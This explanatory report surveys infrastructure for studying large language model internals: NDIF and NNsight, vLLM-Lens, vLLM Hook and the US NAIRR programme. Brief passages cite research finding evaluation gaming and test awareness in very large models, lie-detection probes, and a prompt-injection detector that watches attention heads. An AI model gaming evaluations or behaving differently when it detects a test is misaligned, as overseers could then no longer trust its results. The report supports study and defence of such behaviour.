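# Public research infrastructure for studying the internals of large AI models

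## What it takes to study the inside of a large model

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers set by an automatic training process, so its developers cannot find out why it gave a particular answer by reading the program's code. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such reasons in the model's internal computation. For example, they study where a model stores a fact, or whether an internal signal differs between honest and dishonest answers.

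To study the inside of a large model, a researcher needs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), computers large enough to run it, and software that exposes the steps between input and output. The companies that build the largest models have all three. Most universities lack some of these resources, as do most auditors, the independent organisations that test models or check developers' claims about them. Governments in the United States and the European Union now fund shared computing facilities that supply part of what is missing.

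### From a sentence to a prediction

A small program first cuts a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model has a table with one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each vector is 7,168 numbers long, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026).

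The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 93 of them in Kimi K3. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "Needle" comes to reflect the "Space" before it. The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector; each adds its result to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update in a form that amounts to this:

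x′ = x + A(x) + F(x + A(x))

Here x is the vector entering the layer, A is the attention block, F is the feed-forward block, and x′ is the vector leaving the layer. At any depth, the vector is the original table entry plus everything the blocks have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and most of them look there first because they can separate the sum into the contributions of single components.

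After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token from them (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). If training went well, "Seattle" gets one of the highest probabilities.

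Some of the newest models use something more complex than a single running sum. DeepSeek (2026) widened the residual stream of its V4 models into several parallel vectors, which the model mixes at every layer. Kimi K3 departs further from the standard design, with blocks that draw on a learned weighting of up to nine vectors stored from earlier in the stack. A tool written for a single running sum may need changes before it works on either.

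A model's internals are its weights, activations and gradients. The weights are the learned numbers in the token table, the matrices inside the blocks and the unembedding matrix, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input, including the residual stream, and they are lost after the run unless someone saves them. Gradients measure how much a chosen output, such as the score for "Seattle", would change if each weight or activation changed slightly. Researchers compute them by running the calculation backwards from that output.

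### Five things researchers do with internals

The most basic operation is reading activations, which means copying chosen vectors out of the machine's memory during a run. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company recorded activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters (weights), over 3 billion tokens of text. Multiplying a saved vector by the unembedding matrix shows which token the model would favour if the computation stopped at that layer, a technique known as the logit lens.

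Training a probe goes one step further. The researcher collects labelled texts, such as honest and dishonest statements, saves an activation vector for each, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector, leaving the model unchanged. A speed test of *vLLM-Lens*, an interpretability package released in April 2026, ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples of role-play. Probes take little compute, but a well-known weakness is that high accuracy proves only that the information is present in the vector. Zhang and colleagues stress that the model may not use it.

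Activation patching does test whether a model uses a piece of information. It is an intervention, a deliberate change to a model's input or internal values. The standard demonstration, by Meng and colleagues (2022), takes three runs. In the first, the model completes the Space Needle prompt normally. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops. In the third, the researcher keeps the noise but replaces a single activation with its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried the fact. Meng and colleagues found such activations in early feed-forward blocks at the words "Space Needle" and in later attention blocks at the end of the prompt.

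Patching every location takes a lot of compute because each one needs its own run. A ten-token prompt in a 93-layer model requires 930 runs, one for each token at each layer. Researchers can instead estimate the effect of patching each location by multiplying the difference between its normal and noisy activations by the gradient, which takes two forward runs and one backward run in total. The estimate holds only for small changes, so researchers use it to choose candidates and then patch those individually.

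Researchers steer a model by editing its activations to change its behaviour. The most common method is to average the activations over prompts that show some trait, subtract the average over prompts that show its opposite, and add a multiple of the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model writes. A "happiness" vector, for example, can make the reply to a gloomy prompt cheerful. Sometimes a very small intervention is enough. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) set three numbers inside an 8-billion-parameter model to a high value, which changed the model's continuation of "The truth is the" from "truth" to "lie".

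The last operation uses a sparse autoencoder to separate concepts that are mixed together in a model's activations. Models represent more concepts than they have individual numbers to hold them, so a single number in an activation vector may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a list typically 16 to 128 times as long as the vector. It is trained to rebuild the original vector accurately while using few features at a time. Many of the features then match something a person can name. One, for example, raises the scores of "food" and "Food". The rebuilt vector is never exact, though, so substituting it into the model introduces small errors that can add up until the model no longer behaves like the original.

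### The memory arithmetic

All five operations require running the model, and to run at a useful speed it has to fit in the memory of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. The memory needed for the weights is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. At the usual precision of 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 405 billion weights (Meta's largest Llama 3.1, long a standard object of study) needs 810 GB. One of Nvidia's H200 GPUs has 141 GB, so the weights alone require six of them.

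| Weights in the model | Memory at 16 bits | 141 GB GPUs | Memory at 4 bits | 141 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 1 | 35 GB | 1 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 6 | about 203 GB | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 15 | 500 GB | 4 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5.6 TB | 40 | 1.4 TB | 10 |

These are minimum figures, and a real run also needs memory for activations and working space. The right-hand columns matter because developers increasingly release models at low precision. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI made the weights of Kimi K3 available for download in July 2026. The model is natively 4-bit, but AMD puts its weights at about 191 GiB on each of eight chips, or 1.6 TB in total, somewhat above the theoretical figure.

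Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small share of their weights. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for any one token. This reduces computation, but all the weights must still be readily available because the next token may need a different share.

Researchers also need a lot of storage. Saving one 7,168-number vector per layer for Kimi K3 at 16 bits takes about 1.3 MB per token of text, so a million tokens would fill 1.3 TB. Goodfire saved only a single layer of its smaller model, and the data still took up roughly 33 TB after compression. Recording it took about six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each. Sparse autoencoders are also large, and one covering a single layer of Kimi K3 would have between 1.6 and 13 billion weights. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained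 more than a trillion parameters to build a full set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has only 27 billion parameters.

University groups work at a smaller scale. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) reports on a US National Science Foundation workshop where participants described one 48 GB GPU per researcher, plus a handful of shared machines with eight A100s each, as a common setup. The A100 is an Nvidia GPU from 2020, and eight of the larger, 80 GB version have 640 GB of memory in total. That is too little to hold the 405-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, even if one researcher has the whole machine.

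Survey evidence supports this. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) found that a typical academic could use four GPUs for days at a time, and Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, add that 85% of respondents to such a survey in 2024 had no budget for cloud computing. The *$100K* survey recruited respondents through word of mouth and social media, so its numbers are rough, but a count of published work is consistent with them. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Of the 2025 papers that gave a number of GPUs, 11.7% used nine or more, and that group includes papers from industry. About half of that year's papers gave no usable figure.

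Academics mostly study smaller models, which are enough for many questions. But some behaviour seems to appear only in large models. *vLLM-Lens* cites work by Read and colleagues (2026), who found evaluation gaming in a 750-billion-parameter model and signs of evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is being tested, in a trillion-parameter model. They did not find the same in smaller models.

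### Hardware, software and permission

Groups that obtain the GPUs then face a software problem, because ordinary interpretability tools are built for models that sit on one chip. A large model is split across many chips, and there may be no complete activation on any of them until they exchange results. Fast serving programs also mix tokens from unrelated texts into one batch and split long texts into pieces, so researchers have to work out afterwards which vector belongs to which token. Goodfire had to modify a serving program to match them.

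Sources disagree about how severe the software shortage still is. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) called this kind of work on large models "effectively not possible" with existing methods, and presented a system that handles models of up to 70 billion parameters. That assessment was too pessimistic even when it appeared. In the same month, *vLLM-Lens* ran its lie-detection test on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes, using four machines with four GPUs each. The package supports only the residual stream, so an experiment on individual attention blocks would need extra code.

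This expertise is scarce, and the shortage probably affects which models researchers study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used weak models, although much better ones were available to download. They suspect engineering barriers are the reason. Convenience must also play a part, since small models are quicker to experiment on.

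Researchers also need access to the model's weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is available only through its developer's product or programming interface, so outsiders cannot compute its activations, however many GPUs they have. Public compute programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource and the EU AI Factories help researchers who lack hardware. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared US service that runs researchers' experiments on large open-weight models, provides both hardware and software. None of these programmes can provide weights that a company has not released.

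*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies levels of access to a model using terms from software testing. Black-box access lets a researcher only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some extra signals, such as token probabilities or the model's raw reasoning text, but not full access to the internals. White-box access lets a researcher read the weights, activations and gradients, and usually alter them.

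Black-box access permits none of the five operations above, even when it includes token probabilities. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access in large part because it permits all five. They also describe "de facto white-box access", in which an outsider can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. This arrangement would also permit all five operations.

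## The National Deep Inference Fabric and its software

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free public service that keeps large open-weight models running on a supercomputer in Illinois and lets researchers experiment on their internals over the internet. Users don't need a GPU or a copy of the weights. This resembles the "de facto white-box access" that Casper and colleagues describe, except that anyone can download the models on NDIF. Users write their experiments with NNsight, a library that also works on a laptop or a university's own machines.

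### The grant and the survey

A team under David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, had already released the NNsight library when the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded the university $9 million in 2024. The developers announced the award in *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a thread on a programmers' forum, and said they would hire engineers to build a service around the library. NSF justified the grant by the size of the models, which often have more than 100 billion weights. Academics had no platform for seeing what such a model computes internally.

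Bau's team also tried to measure how far academic research had fallen behind. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues drew the 184 papers in their survey from the 411 works that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* cites, leaving out works such as surveys, software reports and papers that experimented only on closed models. For each paper, they identified the largest open-weight model and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns about 25%. The weak models counted in the 60.6% figure were those that scored under 40%. A small group of papers used models that scored 70% or more.

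The list depends on what one survey cited, and where a model had no recorded score, the team estimated one from its nearest neighbours. A bigger problem with quoting the figure now is that the count ends in 2024 and the 40% line no longer identifies capable models. Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on a single GPU, scores well above it, so a researcher who has never used a large model would count as studying a capable one. A useful new survey would compare the models in each paper with the best open-weight models of the same month.

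### One experiment from start to finish

Researchers usually insert their experimental code between the steps of the program that runs the model. This is only untidy when the model is small, but when it spans many GPUs, a researcher studying how the model stores facts must also know how to divide matrices between chips, and another group cannot repeat the experiment without copying the whole setup. NNsight lets the researcher describe the experiment while someone else's software runs the model.

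NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide* gives an example with two prompts, "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" and "Shaquille O'Neal plays the sport of". The researcher copies the last token's vector at an early layer while the model reads the Rapinoe prompt, then replaces the corresponding vector with it while the model reads the O'Neal prompt. If the answer changes from "basketball" to "soccer", the copied vector contained information about the sport. Suppose the researcher wants to try this on Llama 3.1 405B.

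The researcher's laptop first loads an outline of the model, with the name and shape of every component, while the 810 GB of weights stay on the server. The researcher then writes a few lines inside a marked block, using PyTorch, the library in which most academics build neural networks. NNsight delays running these lines. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present, it first turns them into an intervention graph, a diagram of the experiment that a computer can store and send.

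The definition starts from the model, which is itself a graph C = (V, A, E). V is the set of values, such as the vectors leaving layer 5. A is the set of operations, such as the matrix multiplications inside layer 6. The arrows in E run from each value to the operations that use it, and from each operation to the value it produces. The researcher's code becomes a smaller graph of the same kind, C′ = (V′, A′, E′), and two sets of arrows attach it to the model:

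getters: G ⊆ V × A′

setters: S ⊆ V′ × A

A getter passes a value from the model to one of the experiment's operations, and a setter passes a value from the experiment to one of the model's operations. In the example, a getter passes on the layer's output during the Rapinoe run, an operation in the experiment extracts the last token's vector, and a setter passes that vector to the next layer during the O'Neal run. Another getter collects the final scores, from which the experiment selects the highest-scoring token.

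The arrows may not form a loop, so an edit cannot depend on its own consequences. If a getter runs from a model value v to an experiment operation a′, and a setter runs from an experiment value v′ to a model operation a, then no path may lead from a to v or from v′ to a′. For example, a researcher cannot compute a new input for layer 6 from layer 20's output in the same run, because layer 20 has no output until layer 6 has finished. The researcher can use layer 20's output from an earlier run.

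Before sending an experiment to NDIF, the researcher can test it on "fake" tensors, which have shapes but no contents, to catch errors such as asking for the 20,000th number in a vector of 16,384. NNsight then writes the graph out in JSON, a plain text format, and sends it to NDIF if the code sets remote=True. Without that setting, the same code runs on a local model, so researchers can work out a method on a small model and change little when they move to a large one. Because the experiment is a file, they can also archive it or give it to another group to rerun.

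NDIF's front-end server checks the user's key and places the request in the queue for the chosen model. A router passes it to the first of the machines that hold the model. Each GPU holds a slice of the model's matrices, which is called tensor parallelism. The first machine sends the complete intervention graph to all the others. Each machine then computes its share of the model and carries out the experiment's operations where the getters and setters attach.

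When the run ends, the first machine gathers the results and stores them on the front-end server. The laptop receives a message that they are ready and downloads them. Only values that the researcher has marked with .save() are downloaded. The athlete experiment needs three runs: one to capture the vector, one to get the normal answer about O'Neal and one to get the altered answer. NNsight can bundle all three into a single request, so they wait in the queue only once. The laptop downloads two tokens, and the captured vector stays on the server.

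The team has changed the mechanism since 2024. Current versions of NNsight copy the source code inside the block and run it in a separate thread, which executes alongside the model. When the code needs a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model has computed it. Because the code works with actual values, it can include ordinary conditions, such as editing layer 20 only if a value in layer 5 is large. Anything the code prints comes back to the researcher's laptop as a log message.

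A simpler version of the no-loop rule still applies. Code must request components in the order in which the model computes them. Code that requests layer 5 after layer 20 fails because the run has already passed layer 5. For gradients the order is reversed, because they are calculated backwards through the model. Such errors used to be hard to trace because the code doesn't run where the researcher wrote it. NNsight's error messages now point to the original line.

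### Sharing one copy of a model

On a conventional supercomputer, a researcher gets exclusive use of some GPUs for a set time, spends part of it loading a model, and keeps the GPUs occupied even while thinking about the last result. Interpretability experiments fit this system badly because many are very short. NDIF's *The Fabric* mentions tasks that last a fraction of a second. NDIF keeps the model loaded and runs different researchers' experiments on it. Ten groups with their own copies of Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits would need at least 60 H200s in total, whereas on NDIF they can share six.

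Sharing a model is acceptable only if one group's edits cannot spoil another group's results. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, an intervention applies to a single request and leaves the model's own graph unchanged. Experiments that change weights use a copy of them, so the next user gets the originals.

NDIF also has to respect developers' terms for their models. Meta, for example, asks people to accept a licence before they download Llama from Hugging Face, the main website for open-weight models. NNsight fetches its outline of the model from the same site, so a person without Meta's permission cannot send NDIF a request for Llama either.

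Anthropic built a comparable system, called Garçon, for its own staff in 2021. It lets researchers run any code inside the program that runs the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this unsafe when users share a model, since one person's code could interfere with another's. Garçon therefore gives each user a separate copy. An intervention graph is safer because it can contain only operations that NNsight recognises, including 217 basic PyTorch operations.

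That argument has weakened since NNsight began to run researchers' own Python code. A request is now closer to what Garçon accepts, and its form no longer guarantees that it is harmless, so protection presumably has to come from limits the server places on the code. The risk is small while every model on NDIF is public, because a malicious user could disrupt other people's work but could not steal anything secret. It would be much greater if a company placed a closed model on such a service.

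### Moving the experiment or moving the data

NDIF sends the experiment to the model because the activations are too bulky to send to the researcher. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and its residual stream is 16,384 numbers wide. At two bytes per number, saving the stream after every layer takes

16,384 × 126 × 2 = 4,128,768 bytes,

or about 4.1 MB for each token of text. A 1,000-token document produces 4.1 GB. Over a connection of 60 MB per second, which is what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had in one of their tests, the download would take more than a minute. A million tokens would take 19 hours, and researchers train sparse autoencoders on far more text than that.

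Most experiments do not require the researcher to download the raw vectors. To apply a simple probe, for example, the researcher can upload the probe's 16,384 numbers, about 33 KB at the same precision, and get back one score per token. Training a sparse autoencoder is harder because the researcher must either download the activations or occupy the shared machine for a long time.

Petals is an earlier system for sharing the computing needed to run large models. Volunteers each host a few layers of a model and pass activations along, much as BitTorrent users share pieces of a file. Unlike with NDIF, the researcher's code stays on the researcher's computer. To change something at layer 50, the researcher receives the vectors for every token at that layer, edits them and sends them all back.

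On Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 330 KB in each direction for a ten-token prompt, which is manageable. But patching every token at every layer takes 1,260 runs and moves about 830 MB. A hundred such prompts would move 83 GB, which takes 23 minutes on the same connection. If the server does the patching and returns only the change in the correct answer's score, the results for all hundred prompts total about half a megabyte.

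Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NDIF and Petals on a server with one 49 GB GPU. The two systems were about equally fast at running a model, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. The researchers used private installations of both, so the result reflects the systems' designs rather than how many volunteers were online. Their single GPU was too small to test the very large models Petals was intended for, but the amount of data per token grows with model size.

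They also compared NDIF with the ordinary practice of loading a model on a cluster, using models from Meta's older OPT family with 125 million to 66 billion weights. The task was to patch activations for a batch of 32 prompts, and both setups used the same type of machine, with four H100 GPUs. On the cluster, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. On NDIF it was negligible because the model was already in memory, but communication with the server added a roughly constant delay. NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion weights or more.

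That threshold is easy to misread because the saving comes from skipping the loading step, so it is largest for someone who runs a few experiments and stops. On the H100 machine, NNsight took about six seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B and a third of a second to patch a batch. Someone who loads the model once and patches a thousand batches spends more than five minutes patching, so the six seconds of loading make little difference. They would do better on the local machine unless they bundle the work into a few remote requests, because each request to NDIF adds a delay and perhaps a wait in the queue. The threshold is irrelevant for models that do not fit on the researcher's hardware, which are the models NSF funded the service for.

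NNsight adds almost no delay when used locally. Patching Llama 3.1 8B took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds with NNsight and with each of three rival libraries, baukit, pyvene and TransformerLens. TransformerLens took about 20 seconds to load the model, probably because it first converts the weights to a standard format. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that people with their own machines should choose a library by its features and ease of use.

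### The service in 2026

NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. NSF had planned for the service to use DeltaAI, another NCSA system. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026) still mentions DeltaAI, along with resources from the National AI Research Resource.

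The H200 machine has 1,128 GB of GPU memory in total. An A40 has 48 GB, so each of the smaller machines has 192 GB, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. This hardware probably explains why NDIF labels the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 "hot", which suggests that they are always in GPU memory, but labels Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 only "warm". DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs at least 671 GB at 8 bits, so the H200 machine can hold either of these two models but not both.

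Besides these four, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. Users can ask the service to load other open models, including checkpoints, which are snapshots that some developers save during training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to see when a particular feature appears.

NDIF can now offer Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open-weight model in the 2024 survey, to anyone with an account. But that model came out in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model of 2026, has about 1.6 TB of weights even at low precision. It would not fit on the H200 machine or any other single machine NDIF has.

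NDIF's pages differ on who may use the service. *The Fabric* reserves the NSF-funded computers for education and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. According to NDIF's *Get Started*, all models are open for public use, and anyone can register for a free key. The first rule is more specific and is probably the formal one, so planning a project around NDIF would be risky for a researcher abroad without a US collaborator. Such researchers can still use NNsight on their own machines or set up their own service with NDIF's public server software, as a European counterpart called eDIF has done.

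People who do not program can run some experiments in Workbench, a web application. NDIF also works with PIT-UN, a consortium of 63 universities and colleges, to build a user community that includes people from outside computer science. NDIF's advisory board includes scholars from several other fields.

It is hard to tell how much the service has contributed to research. NDIF counts more than 110 published papers, over 100 universities and laboratories, and more than 1,000 citations. The paper count includes work with NNsight as well as work on NDIF, and a paper that used NNsight on a laptop did not depend on the public computers. A better measure would be the number of studies on models that the researchers could not have run themselves. The obvious studies to count first are those on the 405-billion-parameter model, which NDIF opened to a group of testers in a pilot programme before the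 general launch.

The future of the service is also uncertain. NSF's announcement of the $9 million grant gives no end date. The service will cost money to run for as long as people use it, and new models keep increasing the memory it needs. Free access to a preloaded 405-billion-parameter model might end with the grant, though the software would remain available.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name the lack of closed models as a key limitation of NDIF. Bau and his co-authors encourage companies to adopt the same design for their own products, which they believe companies could do while keeping their weights secret.

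### Faster tools for groups with their own GPUs

Researchers who already have large machines care more about speed. Much of the older interpretability software runs on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is flexible but slow. Companies that serve models to many users prefer programs such as vLLM, which is free and open-source and generates far more text per second on the same GPUs. On its own, vLLM gives users a model's output but not its activations.

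*vLLM-Lens* is a plug-in that adds the access to model internals that vLLM lacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes it. A researcher attaches an instruction to an ordinary request, such as "return the residual stream at layer 21" or "add this steering vector". vLLM processes tokens from different requests in the same batch, so the plug-in tracks which tokens belong to each request and applies the instruction only to those. It moves the saved activations to the computer's main memory, compresses them without loss and returns them with the generated text. Different requests in one batch can use different methods, so an auditor can question a model, steer it and run a lie detector on it at the same time.

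The developers measured the speed of vLLM-Lens by generating 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter OPT model and saving the activations of one layer. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as the Transformers library, 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM version of NNsight and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without saving activations. The developers had tuned the plug-in on the same cluster, which they acknowledge may favour it. vLLM is also especially good at generating a lot of text while copying one layer, so the speed-up for other experiments could be much smaller.

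They also timed their lie-detection test on models of very different sizes, using machines with four H100s each:

| Model | Weights (billions) | GPUs | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 (8-bit) | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

Multiplying the time by the number of GPUs gives about 4 GPU-minutes for Gemma and 71 for Kimi-K2.5. Kimi-K2.5 has 37 times as many weights and needed 18 times as much computing, which is still little enough to repeat the test many times a day. The developers could not get comparable figures for NNsight, which ran out of memory on several machines with more than about 100 samples, even with small models.

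NNsight has been catching up. Its team rebuilt the vLLM version in December 2025 and added tensor parallelism, according to NDIF's *Releases* (2026). The vLLM-Lens developers ran their comparison on NNsight 0.6.3 and also tried an unfinished successor, which matched their plug-in on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. NDIF's *nnsight* shows that the library had reached version 0.8.4, with vLLM support, by 23 November 2026. The tenfold gap is therefore out of date, although the multi-machine results may still favour vLLM-Lens.

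The two tools also differ in which parts of a model they can access. vLLM-Lens handles only the residual stream, which is a practical place to start because it is easier to capture. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of a block's result and the GPUs add their parts together, so they all end up with the same residual stream and the plug-in can copy it from a single GPU. The intermediate results inside an attention block stay split across the GPUs, so capturing them takes more bookkeeping. NNsight can read and change any component of a model, down to single operations inside an attention block, and it can compute gradients. vLLM runs only forward passes, so the gradient shortcut for activation patching needs a different tool.

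The vLLM-Lens paper recommends NNsight or TransformerLens to people who need that range, though it describes NNsight's intervention graphs as hard to debug. The vLLM-Lens plug-in is short, and the paper reports that AI coding agents can add new access points to it fairly easily. If so, its restriction to the residual stream is a modest obstacle for a group that can check the agent's work.

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's own plug-in, which goes further into the attention blocks. It can capture queries and keys, the vectors an attention block uses to work out how much each token should draw on earlier ones. One use is detecting prompt injection, in which outside text, such as a web page, contains hidden instructions to the model. The software measures how much attention selected heads (parallel units in an attention block) give to the original instruction, and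 a low share suggests an attack. An example configuration for an 8-billion-parameter IBM model lists 41 heads to watch. vLLM Hook can also steer a model and feed activations to probes.

IBM designed the plug-in for companies that want to monitor models in service, while the AI Security Institute built vLLM-Lens for research and audits. Both install on top of a program that many organisations already run, which makes it easier to put methods from research papers into practice. Neither includes hardware. The Kimi-K2.5 test used 16 H100s, far more than most academic groups have, so these groups would need time on a larger machine to work on the largest models.

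## The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US government programme, led by NSF, that gives researchers and teachers free computing time, data, software and credits for commercial AI services. NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own, so its staff match projects to machines that federal agencies already fund and to services that companies donate. A research group can apply to NAIRR if it needs full control of a large model, rather than shared access to one on the National Deep Inference Fabric.

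### A $2.6 billion plan and a much smaller pilot

Congress ordered a plan for NAIRR in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NSF and the White House science office then appointed a task force of 12 experts from universities, government and private organisations. The task force's plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources. The task force wanted $750 million in new investment every two years to keep the equipment up to date. An independent organisation would coordinate the programme for another $55 million to $65 million a year. The task force named AI auditing and AI safety among the fields that would benefit.

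They also suggested a pilot that could start sooner. President Biden ordered one in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and NSF launched it in January 2024 with 10 other agencies and 25 companies and non-profits, according to Stanford Research Computing's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. In its first call for proposals, NSF gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". The winners included research on language model safety and a project on agricultural pests, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects*.

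The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now turning it into a long-term programme. On 1 September 2026 the agency announced an operations centre to run it.

### What the $35 million buys

NSF invited bids for the operations centre in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which offered one award of up to $35 million over five years. According to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026), the San Diego Supercomputer Center won the full amount. It will lead the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin.

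The money pays mainly for staff and a website. The staff will support and train users, set up a forum for their feedback, and coordinate the agencies and companies that contribute resources. Within a year they must replace the pilot's website with a single portal where researchers can find and request resources. Separately funded teams now handle applications and technical support, and the centre has two years to take over whatever parts of that work NSF agrees to transfer. NSF will then review the centre's performance, and may later renew the award for another five years.

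None of the $35 million buys GPUs for researchers. NSF's terms exclude buying or operating the hardware that runs their projects, doing research, and holding competitions to choose new resources. This follows the Task Force's design, in which agencies would pay for the machines separately, but the Task Force had assumed they would have $2.25 billion to do so.

The award averages $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the Task Force thought coordination would cost. The gap is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because NSF still pays for the pilot's existing teams through other awards. The centre will work with newer programmes that could add computing power. The most relevant is a $100 million scheme for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, which NSF announced in August 2026.

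### Legal status and yearly funding

No law makes NAIRR permanent, but two versions of a bill called the CREATE AI Act would. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), which two senators from each party introduced on 29 April, would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year of the bill becoming law. The House version, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), would require NSF to establish NAIRR only if the NSF director judged the pilot successful.

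The House Science Committee approved its version in June by 29 votes to 0. As of 17 September, neither that bill nor any of the other 10 covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor.

Neither version of the CREATE AI Act authorises a sum of money. Both would let NSF charge some users if it also offers free access. They also describe NAIRR's purpose more narrowly than NSF does. One of NSF's four goals is to "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust". The two bills list AI research and workforce skills as purposes, and the House version adds research capacity. Interpretability would qualify as AI research, but the law would give it no special standing.

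Congress funds the pilot one year at a time. It provided $30 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. That is about 7% of the yearly average in the Task Force's plan, though the $30 million excludes company donations and supercomputers that NSF funds through other programmes.

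Funding for 2027 looks less secure. FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) reports that President Trump requested about $4 billion for all of NSF, down from $8.75 billion. A House subcommittee proposed $7 billion. The White House has promised $5 billion for AI in science, but this doesn't guarantee NAIRR an increase, because the money will come from the budgets of agencies such as NSF, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

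### How researchers get an allocation

An allocation is a grant of computing time or service credits, with no money for salaries. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe four types:

| Type | Purpose | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Research Resources | Most research projects | Use within 12 months; decision within 3 months |
| Educational Resources | University courses and short training | Similar process to research |
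| Start-Up Projects | Testing code and measuring needs | One resource for up to 3 months; decision within 2 weeks |
| Deep Partnerships | Close work with a contributor, often a company | Vary by partner |

A research proposal is under three pages. Roughly one page explains the scientific aim and another justifies the amount requested, preferably with measurements from a trial run. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, in roughly monthly rounds. They consider whether the method is feasible, whether the team can start immediately and whether it needs NAIRR.

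A committee then matches successful projects to machines. Every organisation that contributes resources has a representative on the committee. It may reduce a project's allocation or choose a different machine if the first choice is full. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks.

Most of the federal computing power comes from NSF supercomputers. In January 2026 the catalogue included five systems with 1,360 GPUs of Nvidia's H100 generation between them. The largest were Vista in Texas, with 608, and DeltaAI in Illinois, with 456. Researchers could also request older GPUs, including those on Delta, which hosts the National Deep Inference Fabric.

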